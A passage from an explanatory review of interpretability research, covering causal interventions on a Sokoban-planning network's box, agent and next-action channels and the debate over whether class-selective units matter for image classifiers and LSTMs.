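| Next-action channels (spread over the whole board) | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels (at the agent's square) | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

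The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are the least surprising, because these channels feed almost directly into the choice of action. The 86.3% for box channels is more interesting, because the edit has to pass through the rest of the planning process. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower score for agent channels to moves on which the agent was pushing a box. The agent channels have no effect on those moves, but the test included them. Repeating the test without those moves would show whether they explain the whole difference.

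The researchers argue that the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent scores support this, but the two box scores differ by only 3.8 points, with margins of error of about 2 points each. Knowing how often similar edits to the unlabelled channels change the action would also help.

**More specific interventions** tested how the network builds a plan. According to the researchers, certain weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. These claims led to several predictions:

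- If the strong path suppresses the weak one, removing the weights between their channels should leave both active. It did so on a level with two equally good paths.
- If negative activations erase failed paths, making them positive should stop the erasing. This worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.
- If the network favours whichever path connects first, it should sometimes choose a longer one. The researchers started it with a path of 13 squares and another of 7, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer path. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path, it chose the shorter one.
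- If plans fade as they grow, strengthening the weights that extend them should help on large boards. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 raised the largest solvable zigzag level from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Much larger increases made the plans chaotic.

The last result is especially convincing because the intervention allowed the network to solve levels that it previously couldn't. Almost any careless change can make a network worse, but few would improve it in this way.

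To see whether other training runs learn the same mechanism, the researchers examined four more networks. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves, a method that agreed only moderately with the handmade labels in the original network. It found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in the new networks. All four had similar weights for extending paths, and most showed suppression between directions. This is good evidence that the same structure develops repeatedly. However, the researchers report the reset and steering results only for the original network, so the replication covers the channels and weights but not the size of their effects.

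The explanation is also incomplete. The network sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't yet explain what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change the plan for no obvious reason.

### Are selective units more important?

In each of these cases, a unit or group with an interpretable response also seems to have a matching function. However, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much ablating it reduces an image classifier's overall accuracy.

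They also found that networks which classified new images well tended to rely less on any single unit or combination of units. This held for networks trained with different proportions of false labels and for networks trained on correct labels. Batch normalisation reduced both the networks' reliance on single units and the units' selectivity. Highly selective units therefore don't necessarily make a network better.

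*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, the reply mentioned earlier, examined classes separately and found that removing one unit can significantly reduce accuracy on some of them. Overall accuracy may barely change. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if losing a unit reduced accuracy on one class from 80% to 30% without affecting the others, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.05 points. Similarly, unit 988 in the LSTM was essential for some singular sentences but had little effect on the mixed test.

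The two papers thus measured different things. The first is evidence that a selective unit may not be important to the network as a whole, and the second that a unit may be important even when overall accuracy barely changes.

Later findings are consistent with both. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights helped to indicate how much it mattered. Leavitt and Morcos's networks, described earlier, were accurate despite being trained to be less selective, which is further evidence that high selectivity isn't necessary.

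Class selectivity is also a narrow way to look for specialised units. A curve detector may respond to clocks, wheels and cups, so it could have a low selectivity index for every class despite being specialised for curves. Testing the unit with synthetic curves could identify its preferred input, and ablating it on images with and without curves could identify its effect.
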